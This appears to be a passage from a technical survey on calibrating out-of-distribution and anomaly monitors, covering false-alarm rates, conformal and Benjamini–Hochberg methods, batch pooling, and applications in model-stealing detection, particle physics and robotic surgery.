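Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 0.1% are OOD. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate raises 800 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 7.4%. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewing them all would take 90 hours a day.

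A stricter threshold only partly solves this. If the scores of normal and OOD inputs are Gaussian with equal spread, lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the detection rate from 80% to 53%. The monitor then raises about 530 true alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision is 35%.

Bates and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The procedure sorts the day's $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $qk/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conformal p-values from the same calibration set depend on one another. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$, averaged over calibration sets.

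The procedure needs a large calibration set. To flag 800 of 1,000,000 inputs with $q=10\%$, it needs p-values of at most 0.00008, which require about 12,500 calibration inputs. With only 1,000 calibration inputs, it would flag nothing unless nearly 10,000 inputs scored below the entire calibration set.

Another option is to filter the alarms. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) sets a conformal threshold for detecting anomalies in a robot's behaviour, then uses a vision-language model to discard the ones that do not threaten the task. In the example above, a filter that keeps 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones would leave 720 true and 999 false alarms, a precision of 42%. The conformal threshold does not limit how many real failures such a filter discards.

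### Pooling inputs into batches

Averaging scores over a batch reveals small shifts that affect every input. Suppose normal scores are Gaussian and OOD scores are lower by half a standard deviation, and each alarm has a 1% false alarm rate. An alarm on single inputs catches 3% of OOD inputs. If whole batches are OOD, an alarm on the average score catches 57% of batches of 25 and 99.6% of batches of 100.

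The same averaging hides isolated OOD inputs. If one OOD input in a batch of 100 scores five standard deviations below the mean, it lowers the batch average by only half of that average's standard deviation. The batch alarm catches it 3% of the time, while an alarm on single inputs would catch it 99.6% of the time. Pooling therefore works only if OOD inputs arrive together, for example from one sensor or one user. Batch alarms are also more sensitive to harmless drift. If normal scores fall by a quarter of a standard deviation, an alarm set to flag 1% of normal batches of 100 will flag 57% of them.

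Calibrating a batch alarm takes some care. Fisher's test, a common way to pool p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that for a batch of $m$ inputs and a large calibration set of $n$, the false alarm rate rises from the intended $\alpha$ to about

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+m/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is its $1-\alpha$ quantile. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, an intended rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. They give a correction to the test that restores the intended rate.

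A simpler solution is to divide the calibration data into batches and rank each new batch's average among the calibration batches' averages. This uses up data quickly. With 1,000 inputs and batches of 25, there are only 40 calibration batches, so the smallest possible p-value is 2.4%. An alarm at the 1% level would need 99 batches, or 2,475 inputs.

Baumgartner and colleagues test whether the latent codes within a time window, taken together, follow a standard Gaussian, which can reveal anomalies that the likelihood misses. On an artificial series with three altered stretches, the window test detected all three, while the likelihood score detected only the first because the flow had placed the other two in regions of high density.

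Window length mattered a great deal. For this four-dimensional series, windows of 20 or fewer measurements were too noisy, while windows of 200 or more diluted the anomalies. The best length was 64, and Baumgartner and colleagues recommend a length on the order of $D^3$ for $D$-dimensional data. For 57 dimensions, this would be about 185,000 measurements, far too many for most alarms. On a benchmark of real series, the likelihood score did better than the window test, averaging 0.41 against 0.34 on series with one variable. Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that these data contain more isolated spikes, which long windows hide.

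### Recent uses

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, used a density monitor to detect model stealing, in which an attacker sends many queries to a model and trains a copy on its answers. They fitted a continuous-time flow to legitimate queries and blocked any query that scored below a threshold. They tested the monitor against two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, which generate artificial queries without access to the original training data. It detected 96.5% of the MAZE queries and 100% of the DisGUIDE queries, with a false alarm rate of 17%.

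These rates stayed the same when the attacker spread the queries over 100 user accounts, because the monitor scores each query separately. PRADA, a defence that pools queries by user, detected 84% of the MAZE queries when they came from one account but none when they came from 100.

Schwarzer and colleagues calibrated the direction of the test as well as the threshold, because likelihood scores can be higher for attacks than for legitimate queries. Legitimate queries are enough to set a threshold in either tail, but choosing which tail to use requires examples of attacks.

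A 17% false alarm rate would block about one in six legitimate queries. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the blocked queries would be attacks. A stricter threshold would lower the false alarm rate but catch fewer MAZE queries. Given the AUROC of 0.921, the monitor would catch at most 71% of them on average across false alarm rates below 17%. Schwarzer and colleagues designed the monitor for energy networks, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 200 attack queries and one run per condition.

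At the Large Hadron Collider, false alarms have to be much rarer. The collider produces 40 million proton collisions per second, and a fast electronic filter selects which ones to keep. In *It's not a FAD*, Vaselli, Pierini and colleagues (2025) trained a small continuous-time flow on 3.5 million simulated ordinary events, with 57 measurements each. Computing the likelihood would take too long, so they scored each event by the squared length of the flow's initial velocity at the input. They estimated that this would take 315 nanoseconds on a programmable chip and use about 6% of the chip's resources.

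Vaselli and colleagues set the false alarm rate to 0.001%, or about 1,000 events a month. For three kinds of hypothetical new particle, the filter kept only 0.04% to 0.06% of the events, although the AUROCs were between 0.68 and 0.84. That is still 40 to 60 times the rate for ordinary events, which may help physicists who want to enrich a sample, but a safety monitor that missed more than 99.9% of threats would be of little use. An earlier autoencoder did better on all of these particles, but when Vaselli and colleagues retrained the same design on their own data, it did worse than the flow. They suspect differences in training data and preprocessing.

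An operator would also need around 10 million calibration events to set such a low false alarm rate with a relative error of about 10%.

In work on robots, Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use a continuous-time flow to map the input to a Gaussian base, then score the input by the squared length of its latent code. Xu and colleagues leave out the volume term because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Leaving it out can change how inputs rank by density unless the flow preserves volume, and neither study tested a volume-preserving flow.

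Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary during a task. The average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use the best score for each case, chosen after seeing the results, so an operator choosing in advance should expect lower figures. Xu and colleagues' own latent-length score was the most consistent.

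Huang and colleagues score short sequences instead of single moments. Their flow learns how the camera view normally looks four steps later, given the preceding views and the robot's commands. This can reveal an abnormal movement even if every frame looks normal. They took the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and set the alarm threshold to the largest of these. Using one score per run avoids treating frames from the same run as independent. The average false alarm rate is at most 5% per run, but with only 19 runs there is a 13.5% chance that the true rate exceeds 10%.

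In the wrist view, the monitor detected 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. Xu and colleagues' score detected 61.9% with the same number of false alarms. Over four training runs, Huang and colleagues' monitor averaged 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms. The results for individual failures varied much more:

| Failure | Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | Huang and colleagues, fixed camera | Xu and colleagues, wrist camera |
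|---|---|---|---|
| Blood obscures the view (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle starts in an unfamiliar place | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grip on the ring drifts sideways | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring misses the post | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Shunt misaligned during insertion | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera freezes | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

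A surgeon could not tell from an average detection rate whether the monitor catches a misaligned ring. Huang and colleagues suggest that their score may miss an unfamiliar starting position because the earlier views are already abnormal, so the next view seems consistent with them. They add that a simple dedicated check might be enough to detect a frozen camera.

### What a safety case needs

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating an accurate monitor as proof of safety. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%, so they recommend redundant monitors that check different parts of the system. They also distinguish OOD inputs from unsafe ones, since a system may handle an unfamiliar input well and may fail on a familiar one.

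Ideally, the monitor responds to features that matter for the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should work normally under a black ceiling, but a monitor that scores the whole image may raise an alarm. A density model weights the ceiling's colour by how unusual it is, regardless of whether it matters for avoiding collisions.

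They also ask for monitoring over several time frames. A lighting failure in a warehouse needs an immediate alarm, while crops growing around a farm robot change the data over weeks. An operator could combine an alarm on single inputs with a slower test for drift, and set the false alarm rate for both together.

The monitor must also respond in time. Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case. Xu and colleagues report that their score takes about 0.04 seconds per step, while a method that compares 256 predicted actions takes 1.45 seconds. These averages help in choosing a method, but a safety case needs an upper limit on running time that holds for every input.

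### Inputs designed to look normal

Calibration limits how often normal inputs raise an alarm, but it guarantees nothing about inputs chosen to avoid one. The accepted region usually contains many inputs the normal source would never produce, such as those on a bridge, and an attacker needs only one that is harmful. A high detection rate on a fixed set of attacks does not measure how hard it is to find such an input. An attacker who can observe the alarms or train a similar model can adjust an attack until it passes.

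Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes their density model into account could narrow the gap in likelihood. The two attacks they tested were not designed to do this, so their detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the monitor. If a deployed system may face deliberate attacks, its operator needs to test attacks aimed at the monitor and limit the harm an accepted input can do.
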